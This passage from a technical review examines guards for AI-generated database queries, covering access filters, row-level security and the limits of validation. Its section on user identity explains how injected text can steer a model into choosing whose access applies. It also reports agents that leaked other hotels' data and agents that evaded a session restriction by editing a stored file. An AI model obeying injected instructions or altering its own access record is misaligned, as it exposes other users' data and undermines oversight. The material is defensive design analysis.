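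Only 9 of the 82 SQL questions triggered a revision. The first draft passed every check for the other 73, which suggests that most of the improvement came from telling the model the rules. Even if all nine revisions corrected access violations, they would account for only about nine of the 35 percentage points.

The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring reused the guard's own checks. A query that broke a rule in a way the checks can't detect would pass the guard and then count as compliant, so the zeros across four models were close to inevitable. The vehicle-safety test is better evidence because a query that included other manufacturers' complaints would usually not have matched the handwritten answer.

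A fair test would vary the two factors separately:

| | Model doesn't know the access rule | Model knows the access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing enforces it | 35% (definitions only) | not tested |
| Code enforces it | not tested | 0% (GROUND) |

The most useful missing result is at the top right, where GROUND's full prompt would run with the checks switched off. Scoring the first drafts from GROUND's runs would give nearly the same information. The scoring should also be independent of the guard. One way is to run each query twice, once on the full database and once on a copy with only the rows the user may see. If the answers differ, the query used forbidden rows.

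Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested something close to the missing case. They gave models the user's access policy and enforced nothing. Their small test of row-level rules used 298 combinations of a question and a user role:

| Model | Violations | Refused a permitted request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 9.9% |
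| GPT-4o-mini | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 50.3% | 0.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with GROUND's, because the questions and models differ and a model could also commit a violation by answering when it should have refused. But like GROUND's, they suggest that a good model follows most access rules it knows about, while a weak one often doesn't. Newer models probably do better. Even so, at a violation rate of 2%, a hospital that runs 1,000 queries a day would have about 20 violations daily.

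With rules about columns instead of rows, GPT-5's violation rate rose on harder databases, from 2.6% on Spider to 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which has larger databases and includes commands that change data.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model didn't solve the problem either. On BIRD, it lowered DeepSeek-Coder's violation rate from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. With the columns hidden, GPT-5-mini more often answered a different question using the permitted columns. It also correctly guessed the names of forbidden columns about twice as often as it had used them when they were visible.

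A second model can check the first one's query against the policy. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares this design with leaving the decision to one model. But the second model can make mistakes too. Fei and Yang recommend that ordinary code outside the model make the final decision.

### Stronger places to enforce a rule

GROUND asks the model to write the access filter and then checks that it did. Fixed code can add the filter itself, so that nothing depends on the model remembering it. The code has to put the filter in the right place, however. Suppose that a user may see only Cardiology, and that the code adds a condition to the end of a query about both steroids:

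```sql
WHERE drug_code = 'D201' OR drug_code = 'D202'
  AND ward_code = 'W12'
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this limits prednisolone to Cardiology but includes patients who received prednisone on any ward. Brackets around the model's conditions would fix it. A cleaner method replaces the table with a filtered version:

```sql
WITH permitted AS (
  SELECT * FROM administrations WHERE ward_code = 'W12'
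)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM permitted
WHERE drug_code = 'D201' OR drug_code = 'D202';
```

Now the model's conditions can only narrow the permitted rows. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) describes a system that rewrites queries in this way, and *Data Flow Control* (2026) presents a rewriting layer for AI agents that works with any database.

The code must filter every table that holds restricted data, including tables that the query only joins. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) examined a hotel-management system in which many hotels share one database. When a guest returns, a booking at one hotel may point to a customer record that another hotel created. For one pair of tables, 15.7% of rows linked different hotels in this way. A query that filtered only the bookings would have exposed other hotels' guest names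 and telephone numbers.

#### Parameterised queries

Even in the record design, a value from the model can change the query if the fixed code pastes it in as text. For example, if the ward field contains `W12' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after `W12` ends the value early, and the database parses the rest as a condition that is always true.

A *parameterised query* prevents this. The application sends the database a query with placeholders, such as `:ward`, and sends the values separately. The database treats each value only as data, so it looks for a ward with that strange code and finds none.

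OWASP's *C3* (2018), guidance from a software security organisation, warns that some parts of a query can't be parameters and need exact matching against a list instead. Table names are a common example. Parameters also don't restrict what a user can see, since W14 is a valid value even if the user has no access to Cardiac Surgery. And they offer little protection when the model writes the SQL itself, because the model then controls the query as well as the values.

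#### Accounts and constraints

The application connects to the database through an account whose permissions limit the damage a query can do. Cloudflare's *How to prevent SQL injection* recommends giving each account only the access it needs. A system that answers questions doesn't need to change data, so it should use a read-only account. If the guard then lets a `DELETE` command through by mistake, the database rejects it. A time limit on each query similarly limits the resources it can use, even if the guard's estimate of how much data the query will read is wrong.

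When a system has to write data, the database's own *constraints* can reject impossible values, such as a dose of zero or less, or a ward code that isn't in the `wards` table. These constraints apply to every program that uses the database, including ones that bypass the guard. They can't detect a plausible mistake, such as recording 40 mg for a patient who received 4 mg.

#### Row policies

Many databases can also add the access filter themselves. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes this feature, *row-level security*, in PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Oracle. Users write ordinary queries, and the database applies the restriction to each one. In PostgreSQL, the hospital could write:

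```sql
ALTER TABLE administrations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_wards ON administrations FOR SELECT
USING (ward_code IN (SELECT ward_code FROM staff_wards
                     WHERE login = current_user));
```

The `staff_wards` table lists the wards each member of staff may see, and `current_user` is the login of the database connection. Any query the model writes, nested or not, returns only rows from those wards.

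According to PostgreSQL's manual, superusers always bypass row policies, and so does a table's owner unless the owner chooses to be subject to them. An application that connects with the account that created the tables may therefore get no protection from the policy.

A row policy also hides data without explanation. If a user with access only to Cardiology asks about Cardiac Surgery, the count is zero, and the user may believe that nobody there received prednisolone. The same happens if an administrator switches on row security and forgets to write a policy, because the default is to show no rows, according to Arch Linux's *CREATE POLICY*. So the guard should still check the user's access before running the query and tell the user about any restriction, while the database enforces it.

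Row policies don't replace the rules about formulas and counting, because a query that counts doses instead of patients is still wrong when it runs only on permitted rows.

Baig and colleagues compared database enforcement with a weaker design for cases where nobody can change the database. In the weaker design, all queries must go through one piece of application code, which adds the filter and refuses raw SQL. Programmers can't forget the filter, but any code that opens its own connection can read every hotel's data. With database views, the account has no right to read the underlying tables, so code that tries to read them directly gets an error.

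The database version was also faster for users with access to many hotels. With 20 hotels, a query took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 10 seconds through the application code. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to a missing index.

### Where the user's identity comes from

All these filters depend on knowing who the user is. Letting the model write the user's identity into the record, as another field next to the ward and the drug, is unsafe if hostile text can reach the model. A model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email, a document or a patient's notes can influence what it writes. If the access filter uses a name from the model's output, anyone who can influence that output can choose whose access applies.

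The application should take the user's identity from the verified login session and pass it to the guard or the database without involving the model. The model can still fill in the ward, because the filter limits that choice to wards the user may see.

A server that checks only the user's access rights can still give the model data from outside the current task. Baig and colleagues tested AI agents whose user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In one version, the agent named a hotel in each call to the server, which checked that the user had access to it. In 41 trials, the agent received a normal-sounding request to compare the hotel with another. It asked the server for the other hotel's data in 26 of those trials and received it every time.

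Those 26 cases may not have been breaches, since the request appeared to come from a user who was allowed to see both hotels. The danger is clearer when the instruction comes from someone else. When the instructions were obviously hostile, the older GPT and Gemini models revealed the other hotel's data in 18 and 27 of 36 trials respectively, while Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models never did. A company that switches models could therefore change its risk without noticing.

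Telling the agent never to access another hotel prevented all leaks in 33 trials with the normal-sounding request, but only with models that were already fairly resistant. The most reliable version had the server take the hotel from the session instead of the request, so the agent couldn't name another hotel through the tool. Some agents still got around this because the experiment stored the session's hotel in a file they could edit. The record of the user's identity therefore has to be stored where the model can't change it.

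Database sessions can have the same weakness. Many applications use one shared account and store the user's identity in a session variable that the row policy reads. A model that writes unrestricted SQL may be able to change that variable. SQL Server can lock the value until the connection closes, but MySQL can't. Applications also tend to reuse open connections to save time, and a connection that still carries the previous user's identity gives the next user the wrong access. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which added about 0.6 seconds to each one over their network.

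## What a passed check proves

When a record has passed every check, it is tempting to conclude that the query is safe to run, meaning that it will return what the user asked for and nothing the user may not see. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The registry is right.
2. The rules are right.
3. The rules cover every error the model could make.
4. The guard's corrections kept the meaning of the output.
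5. Every error shows in the output.

If all five assumptions hold, the conclusion follows, because any error would show in the output and a correct rule would catch it. Real systems violate all five. A developer can improve the registry, the rules and the corrections, but some errors never show in the output, so adding rules to the guard won't catch them.

### A wrong list and a wrong rule

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital software that looks up patients' drugs in coded lists. One hospital's alert reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included every product that contained varenicline, then sold as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically,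 and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it, although every code on the list was real and current. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

Such lists also determine which patients a query counts. A tool meant to find older adults on several blood-pressure drugs for a clinical trial also picked up people who used minoxidil for hair loss. Similarly, if the hospital's registry expands "steroids" into a list that includes eye drops, a count of patients on steroids will wrongly include those who use only the eye drops. The guard can't detect this error, because it checks the query against that same list. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that contain both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and one that acts only locally, since such combinations are often mistakes.

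A rule can be wrong even when the lists are right. Another organisation's software warned doctors who prescribed two drugs of the same kind, but ignored pairs taken by different routes. That exception makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but it also suppressed the warning when patients already taking one anticoagulant by mouth were about to get another by injection, a combination that was probably inappropriate.

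### Errors that no rule covers

Few developers say how much their rules leave out. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, do. They work at CLEARSY, a French company that checks data for the European Train Control System, which uses stored distances and speed limits to supervise trains. Their catalogue has 147 rules from four of the system's specifications, and they worked out which ones a program could test using a model of the track alone:

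| Subject of the rules | Number | Testable from the track model? |
|---|---|---|
| Track layout | 43 | yes |
| Content of messages to trains | 45 | no, a program must first decode the messages in full |
| Behaviour of the onboard computer | 30 | no, this requires simulating the train |
| Operating procedures | 19 | no, the data don't include them |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | no, other equipment and tests handle this |

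The company has so far turned 22 of the 43 testable rules into code, which is 15% of the 147 rules in the catalogue. Data that pass all 22 could still break any of the other 125. The company has also written 60 rules of its own, for example that no position on the track may be negative. These bring its total to 82, but they don't raise the 15% because they aren't in the catalogue.

Lecomte and Germain ran 42 of the rules on a test track with deliberate mistakes. Twenty-eight found no violation, seven found planted mistakes, and seven returned "NONE" because the track had nothing for them to check. For instance, a limit on the length of a certain kind of cable loop does not apply to a track without loops, but many programs would report that the track passed.

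The hospital's guard should make the same distinction. If a record has no daily dose, the check on dose limits has nothing to test. An honest report on that record would look like this:

```json
{
  "passed": ["schema", "codes_exist", "ward_access"],
  "not_applicable": ["dose_range"],
  "not_checked": ["matches_request"]
}
```

Claude drafted the railway rules and some test scenarios. Lecomte and Germain report that the company's train simulator refused to load a well-formed scenario file, and they present this as evidence that their safeguards work. However, the simulator rejected the file because it lacked two checksums, numbers that a separate program calculates from the file's contents. A file with correct checksums and a wrong speed limit would have passed that test.

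A hospital has no official specification of every requirement a question about patients must meet, so its developers can't calculate a figure like 15%. They can at least list the kinds of error they know about and mark which ones have a rule to catch them.

### Corrections that change the meaning

The hospital schema limits `min_doses` to 100. If a user asks for patients who received at least 120 doses, the model correctly writes 120, and the record fails the range check. A rule that lowers any excessive value to the maximum would change it to 100. The record then passes, and the count includes patients who received between 100 and 119 doses.

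Repair by a model carries the same risk. Two of MapleDoctor's 75 mis-repairs broke a negation or contradicted a condition in the query. A developer can make this premise true by switching off all corrections, but this will lead to more retries and refusals.

### One record, two requests

Two people use the hospital's system on the same day. One asks how many Cardiology patients have received prednisolone since March 2026, and the other asks the same about March 2025. The model misreads the second question and returns the same record to both:

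```json
{
  "measure": "patient_count",
  "ward": "W12",
  "drug": "D202",
  "from": "2026-03-01"
}
```

The record is right for the first user and wrong for the second. The guard's verdict depends only on what the guard receives:

```text
verdict = guard(record, registry)
```

The record and the registry are identical in the two cases, so the verdict must be identical too, and every possible verdict fails somebody:

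| Verdict | User who asked about 2026 | User who asked about 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | right count | count leaves out a year |
| Correct the date to 2025 | count includes an extra year | right count |
| Send back to the model | the guard rejects a right record | the model may correct the date |
| Refuse | no answer | no wrong answer |

Sending the record back to the model doesn't solve the problem. The model may well return the same record for the first user, since that record was correct, and the guard would have to reject it again. Asking the user works because the reply contains new information, but the guard would have to ask every user whose record looks like this.

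The cost depends on how often the record is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 requests produce it and that it is right for 970 of them. A guard that accepts it lets 30 wrong answers through, and a guard that rejects it blocks 970 right ones. Accepting only some of them at random is no better. If the guard accepts a fraction *a*, the expected number of mistakes is

```text
30 × a + 970 × (1 - a)
```

which is smallest when *a* is 1. For any record, then, the guard makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two groups. More rules can't lower that number. Extra inputs such as the date or the user's login help only if they differ between the right cases and the wrong ones.

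The argument applies only to errors that would be right for some other request. No request made in 2026 would need a count of doses given since March 2062, so a rule can safely reject that date. But a wrong filter usually answers a question that somebody might have asked, and wrong filters are common. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports an audit, carried out largely by an AI labeller, that found 288 semantic errors in queries from four open-weight models. Of these, 129 were wrong filters and 44 were wrong joins, the next most common kind. In *EntSQL* (2026), a missed or misread condition was also the most common fault among 982 failed queries that Qwen 3.6 Max wrote for business questions.

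Having the model copy the user's words into the record helps, as it did with "the cardiac ward". If the record contains "since March 2025" next to a date in 2026, the guard can compare them. But if the model also misreads the year when copying, the two records are identical again. To tell the cases apart reliably, the guard must receive the request directly rather than through the model.

The same problem arises if a developer uses the guard's verdict to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a score for each query and learns to write queries that score well. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if queries with a certain error score the same on average as queries without it, this training does nothing that specifically reduces that error. In the paper's simulation, the score reflected only whether a query returned the right result. Errors in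 filters, which usually changed the result, fell from 30% of queries to 0.4%, while unnecessary joins that left the result unchanged stayed at 20% after 2,000 training steps. Training a model to satisfy the guard would likewise do nothing to directly reduce errors that the guard can't detect.

### LocalIntent

Liu and colleagues measured this gap in October 2026 with LocalIntent, their system for controlling smart buildings. "Turn on the meeting-room lights" asks for an immediate action, while "turn on the meeting-room lights whenever occupancy is detected" asks for a standing rule. If the model answers the second request with an immediate command, the command is valid, but the lights come on only once instead of every time occupancy is detected.

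LocalIntent's registry lists the identifier, type and zone of each device and sensor in the building. For each device, it also lists the permitted actions and the type, unit and range of every parameter. For each sensor, it lists what the sensor measures and which conditions can trigger a rule.

The system first has the model classify a request as ordinary or as calling for a standing rule. If the model returns neither answer, fixed code decides by looking for words such as "whenever". For an ordinary request, a second call to the model then produces a command, a question to the user or a refusal. For a standing rule, it produces one trigger and one action. Finally, a validator written in ordinary code checks the structure, looks up the devices and sensors, tests the actions and parameters against the registry, and checks that the parts of a rule fit together.

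The researchers wrote 101 ordinary requests and 54 requests for rules, and ran them through four small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on a laptop. They compared LocalIntent with a generic design that also classifies the request before writing the output, but has less detailed prompts:

| Matches the reference answer | Generic design | LocalIntent | LocalIntent with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
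| Ordinary requests: device and action | 39.6% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary requests: action and parameters | 30.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |
| Rules: trigger sensor, device and action | 26.4% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Rules: whole trigger, action and parameters | 5.6% | 44.9% | 48.6% |

The last row is stricter than the one above it because the trigger's threshold must also be right. A rule can use a real sensor and a valid number but still open the blinds at the wrong light level.

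The four models produced 620 outputs in the main LocalIntent runs, and 511 of them passed the validator. Only 234 of those 511 (46%) also passed every measure that compares an output with the reference answer, and the other 277 failed at least one.

The repair variant gives the model one more attempt when validation fails. It keeps the new output only if that output passes the validator and makes no unnecessary changes. When the researchers compared each output before and after repair, 27 more had the right action and parameters afterward, and the totals for the other measures didn't fall. But the model gets a second attempt only after a failed check, so repair can't fix wrong outputs that pass.

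Not all of the 277 mismatches are harmful errors. The reference answers are incomplete, and for five pairs of rule requests the researchers later accepted two different actions as right. An output also counts as a mismatch if it fails just one of the measures. But some examples in the prompts overlap with the test requests, which probably raised the models' scores above what they would get on new requests. The study covers one building, with one output per model and request, and all its rule requests are clear and possible to carry out. The models tested are also far weaker than the leading ones, so we can infer little about leading models from the 54% failure rate.

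### What share of errors is visible?

Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed count of error types for text-to-SQL. They examined 4,602 queries that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had written for BIRD and Spider and that didn't match the reference results. Three researchers labelled the errors, and the work took about 840 hours. They ended up with 27 types in seven categories, one of which is for queries that only appeared wrong, often because the reference itself was wrong. The table adds up their counts for the others and splits the category of leftover errors in two:

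| Category | Example | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a function that doesn't exist | 73 | 2.0% |
| Schema | a column from the wrong table | 316 | 8.6% |
| Logic | `=` where `IN` is needed | 75 | 2.1% |
| Convention | a filter on a value the column can't hold | 485 | 13.3% |
| Semantic | a count of the wrong thing | 1,129 | 30.9% |
| Rare types | various | 120 | 3.3% |
| Unclassifiable | a query that needs a complete rewrite | 1,457 | 39.9% |

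The first four categories, 26% of the errors, are detectable without reading the question. Nobody knows how many of the unclassifiable errors a guard could catch. Excluding these and the rare types raises the detectable share to 46%, so a guard that doesn't read the question still misses more than half of the remaining errors.

That share seems to fall as models improve. The study includes three direct comparisons between the two models, and in each the errors detectable without the question fell faster than the rest:

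| System and benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL on BIRD | 192 of 786 (24%) | 77 of 448 (17%) |
| MAC-SQL on Spider | 41 of 188 (22%) | 11 of 108 (10%) |
| DEA-SQL on Spider | 36 of 143 (25%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |

Nair and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BIRD. When the model wrote queries on its own, 589 of its 684 wrong queries had semantic errors. With CHESS, a more accurate system, 490 of 497 did. ("Semantic" is broader here and includes, for example, filters that match no rows.) *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports a test with Claude Opus 4.6 in which a self-correction step fixed every execution error except timeouts and one undefined column, but none of the semantic errors.

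However, Nair and colleagues report that nine checks that use the database but no language model detected 45–60% of the semantic errors in four systems, in about 30 milliseconds per query. These checks look for symptoms, such as a needlessly complicated join, that are more common in wrong queries than in right ones, so the result is consistent with the argument about the two requests. With CHESS, nearly half of the queries that the join check flagged gave the right result. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a query again, but a guard that rejected every flagged query would block many good ones.

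### Valid records with wrong values

JSON records show the same gap as SQL. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting JSON with a reference answer. The texts were encyclopedia passages, transcribed document images and meeting transcripts. An output that broke the schema scored zero for its values.

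| Source | Most accurate model | Outputs that fitted the schema | Values that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

On text, GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records matched the reference completely. In one audio example, a meeting had discussed customers aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". A range check would accept both, and a registry lookup couldn't catch the error because no registry contains the ages mentioned in a meeting.

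The scoring is strict. "United States" gets no credit where the reference has "American", and neither do the right items in the wrong order. A second measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, puts GPT-5.4 at 88.7% on text instead of 82.5%. On audio, the best score by that measure is still only 46.4%. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models would probably do better. (They included a model of their own, which came sixth overall.)

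Constrained decoding made little difference to the values. In a test of three models on the audio questions, enforcing the schema changed the share of matching values by -0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### Real codes for the wrong condition

Medical coding is a good test of the registry check because the official list of codes is public and a wrong code is often next to the correct one on the list. In ICD-10-CM, M25.561 means pain in the right knee and M25.562 pain in the left. I11.0 means heart disease caused by high blood pressure, with heart failure, and I11.9 means the same disease without heart failure.

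Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, found many such near misses. With a simple prompt, their best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an F1 of 43.0% on exact codes. The score rose to 53.8% when they also accepted codes that were wrong only in the last two levels of the classification.

Comparing each code with a written name, as the guard can do for prednisolone, would catch some of these errors. In the knee example from Yuan and colleagues, the model wrote the right description next to the wrong code. But in another case, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and added a diabetes code. The code and its name would have agreed, and only the patient's notes could have shown the mistake.

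*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing what a perfect existence check achieves. Its AI agents read hospital discharge summaries and searched the official ICD-10-CM lists. The search tools rejected any code the agent hadn't already found in those lists, so no invented codes could get through. Even so, only 36–56% of the codes submitted by each of the six models were right, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 56% and GPT-5.2 at 50%. For 74–95% of the wrong codes, depending on the model, the agent had looked up the full official entry before submitting the code.

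The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the answer key came from one hospital's own coders, who sometimes recorded conditions that the summaries don't mention. The agents also left out codes. Coding an injury properly takes several codes, including ones for its cause and the place where it happened, and most of the codes missing from such cases had never turned up in the agents' searches. The tools checked each submitted code but not whether the set was complete, which Yock and colleagues left to an instruction in the prompt. A rule could flag an injury code that has no code for its cause, since that gap shows in the output, but it couldn't identify the cause, such as a fall down the stairs or off a ladder.

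## Checks that compare the output with the request

A guard that receives both the user's question and the record can check whether they match. For example, it can accept a record for March 2026 if the user asked about that month and reject the same record if the user asked about March 2025. It can make similar comparisons using the document from which a model took its values, or the answer the database returns. Fixed rules can make some of these checks, and a second model can make more of them, but less predictably.

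### Tracing values in both directions

Suppose that the model writes SQL for the question about prednisolone and leaves out the date:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM administrations
WHERE ward_code = 'W12'
  AND drug_code = 'D202'
  AND status = 'given';
```

The query uses names and codes that exist, counts distinct patients, and has the required filter on `status`. But it counts patients from every year in the database.

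*Evidence tracing* requires every value in the output to come from identifiable words in the request. Here, fixed code can trace `D202` to "prednisolone" and `W12` to "cardiac ward", if the hospital has made that phrase an alias of Cardiology. The value `given` comes from the registry's required filter, so the guard has to allow that as an origin too. The query then passes. Tracing from the output to the request finds values the model added, such as a second drug, but not conditions it left out.

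To find the missing date, the guard has to start from the request. It searches the question for phrases it recognises and looks for a matching part of the query:

| Phrase in the request | Expected in the query | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| "how many patients" | a count of distinct patients | yes |
| "cardiac ward" | `ward_code = 'W12'` | yes |
| "prednisolone" | `drug_code = 'D202'` | yes |
| "since March" | `given_on >= '2026-03-01'` | no |

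The guard can then send the query back with a message that names the missing phrase. The same comparison catches a date in the wrong year.

This works only for phrases that somebody has written a rule for. It is easy to write one for "since March" but not for "since the new consultant started". The rules can also find conditions that aren't there, for example by matching the "may" in "patients who may have received prednisolone" as a month. The guard can catch some of the conditions the rules miss by removing the recognised phrases and common words from the request and checking what remains. If "over 70" remains, the guard can detect that the query ignores part of the request, even without a rule for ages.

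### Negated and past conditions

A phrase can appear in the request and still be used wrongly in the query. For example, "Which Cardiology patients were not given prednisolone?" names the same ward and drug as a question about patients who did receive it. A guard therefore has to look for words such as "not", "except" and "without" near each phrase it traces, and require a matching exclusion in the query when it finds one.

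Zabolotnii's form-filling system has rules of this kind for four items. It records active cancer only if the text contains both a word for cancer and a sign that the disease is active, such as "chemotherapy" or "progression", so "family history of cancer" is not enough. For a heart rhythm disorder, it requires a specific term and rejects the entry if the text mentions a normal rhythm. For acute coronary syndrome, it requires terms specific to that condition plus supporting evidence. It rejects breathlessness if the text contains an explicit denial of it.

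These rules cut the false positives for the four items from 46 to 14 on 80 English notes. Zabolotnii writes that the rules kept the correct answers, but gives no count. The system still produced 170 false positives on those notes, most for other items. The rhythm rule can also be wrong, because a patient with an intermittent disorder may have a normal rhythm on the day of the test.

A more basic weakness is that the rules appear to run on the model's summary of the note rather than the note itself. If the doctor wrote "denies breathlessness" and the model summarised this as "breathlessness", the rule can't detect the denial.

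Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, describes a system that applies five checks to each diagnosis code a model proposes for a hospital note:

| Check | Rule | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The code exists in ICD-10 | exact lookup |
| Evidence | The note supports the code | similarity of embeddings |
| Negation | The note doesn't deny the condition | phrases such as "ruled out" |
| Time | The patient has the condition now | phrases such as "history of" |
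| Exclusion | The code doesn't conflict with another | exact lookup |

Yu proves that the format check alone prevents any invented code from getting through. The checks for evidence, negation and time are heuristics, and Yu offers no guarantee for them.

On 5,000 notes, 88% of the system's codes were right according to the results table, though the abstract gives 92%. The figure was 82% without the negation check and 85% without the time check. These comparisons need caution because the table also shows invented codes appearing when only the negation check is off, which contradicts the proof. It also shows the system finding fewer of the correct codes after a filter is removed, although removing a filter should let more of them through.

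Yu's examples show how hard it is to tell from a fixed phrase whether a condition is past or current. In one, "history of atrial fibrillation" describes a past condition, and the system rightly assigns no code. In another, a patient with a "history of asthma" arrives with an acute attack. The asthma is current and needs a code, but a rule that treats every "history of" as past would reject that code.

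### When the source contains the mistake

Tracing assumes that the source is written correctly. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography*, using 1,342 Portuguese reports from a Lisbon hospital. The models had to extract two kinds of pressure measurement for each of five vessels, and most of the ten fields were empty in a typical report. A confirmation step then searched the report for each extracted number and deleted any it couldn't find.

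The researchers expected this to raise precision, but for some models it fell slightly. With GPT-OSS and a simple prompt, precision went from 87.1% to 87.0% and recall from 88.4% to 87.9%. The model had corrected typing errors that the doctors had made, and the pattern search then failed to find the corrected values:

| In the report | Extracted by the model |
|---|---|
| `,93` | 0.93 |
| `089` | 0.89 |
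| `0, 75` | 0.75 |
| `,099` | 0.099 |

The last row is doubtful, since the doctor probably meant 0.99. A range check would be more useful there than a text search.

The losses are small, about nine of the 1,820 measurements in the GPT-OSS run. When the researchers used constrained decoding, GPT-OSS reported many values the doctors had not recorded. The same confirmation step then raised precision from 65.7% to 85.8%, while recall fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. So the step is worth having when a model often invents values, and has little effect or does slight harm when the model rarely invents them.

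A better design would have the model return each value along with the exact characters it read. Code can then confirm that `,93` is in the report and apply a separate rule to convert it to 0.93. If no rule covers the change, a person can look at the passage. The quotation also helps when a real measurement is assigned to the wrong vessel, an error the number search can't detect.

### Which constraints need the source text

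Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose that developers declare such checks in the query language, much as they already declare that a dose must be above zero. They worked with Rhode Island Hospital on the design, which is a proposal and not a tested system. It has six classes of constraint:

| Class | Example | Needs the source text? | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
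| Domain | A dose is within a range | no | fixed code |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | no | fixed code for listed words, a model for topics |
| Grounding | Extracted test results appear in the patient's record | yes | fixed code for copied text, a model for summaries |
| Soundness | A diagnosis follows from the record | yes | a model |
| Relevance | An extracted history is medical, not social | yes | a model |
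| Assertion | Web links in a report work | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |

According to Lee and colleagues, most constraints developers want belong to the domain class. The registry and schema checks already cover these. Most of the classes that must be checked against the source also need a model to check them. The exception is copied text, where code can test whether the source contains the output word for word, although that test would reject the corrected measurements from Lisbon.

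The proposal also addresses cases where a summary is checked against another summary. If a developer requires a summary of a patient's medical history to be grounded, the system also checks that the extracted history is grounded in the original record, so the summary can be traced back to what the doctor wrote.

### What the result reveals

Some errors are easier to see in the answer than in the query. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The model gets the branch name wrong and looks for the gender "Female", which the database stores as "F". The query returns 0, which looks suspicious; the right answer is 26. With both values corrected, it returns 23, which looks plausible but is still wrong because the query also joins customer numbers to account numbers.

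The system, SQLens, uses 14 *signals*, each checking for one symptom of an error. Nine use the database. For example, one flags results that are empty or have a column containing only zeros or missing values, and another runs each condition separately to find any that match no rows. The other five come from a single call to a model that reads the question and the query. One of these checks for conditions in the question that the query omits, such as when the question asks for active employees but the query doesn't filter on employment status.

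Individual signals can be precise but miss most errors. In tests on queries from CHESS, the most accurate system tested, 98% of the queries flagged for an abnormal result were wrong, but this signal flagged only 13% of all the wrong queries. As with MapleDoctor's check for empty results, a hospital should expect more false alarms than on BIRD. The signal for ignored conditions found six errors in CHESS's queries and raised eight false alarms.

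SQLens therefore combines the signals by treating each one as a vote on whether a query is wrong. It adds three votes that can count in the query's favour: one if no signal has flagged it, one if no database signal has, and one if no model signal has. A statistical model estimates how reliable each vote is from how the votes agree with one another, without using any correct answers. SQLens then trains a classifier on the resulting estimates.

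The baseline in the comparison below is asking the model whether the query answers the question. The questions came from BIRD, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and judged all the queries.

| System that produced the queries | Asking the model: precision / recall | SQLens: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58% / 10% | 58% / 49% |
| DIN-SQL | 87% / 43% | 82% / 76% |
| MAC-SQL | 66% / 8% | 63% / 45% |
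| CHESS | 51% / 16% | 53% / 45% |

Combining signals found far more of the errors at about the same precision, but about half of the flags on CHESS's queries were still false alarms.

SQLens can also pass its findings to the model for repair, one error at a time. A model then chooses between the old query and the new one. This repaired 40 of CHESS's queries and broke 12, raising accuracy from 67.9% to 69.7%. On queries generated with the plain prompt, it repaired 66 and broke 16, while asking the model to debug its own queries without the signals repaired 22 and broke 21. Gong and colleagues intend SQLens for offline checking because it may be too slow for live use.

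Fixed code can also detect a missing date filter by comparing the request with the earliest and latest `given_on` among the rows that the query counted. If the user asked about doses since March and the earliest dose is from 2019, the filter is missing or wrong, even if the count looks reasonable.

Another check is to ask the model for the same query several times and compare the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes small predictors that identify when further attempts are unlikely to change the level of agreement. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model that misreads "since March" once may misread it every time.

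### Asking a model to find the error

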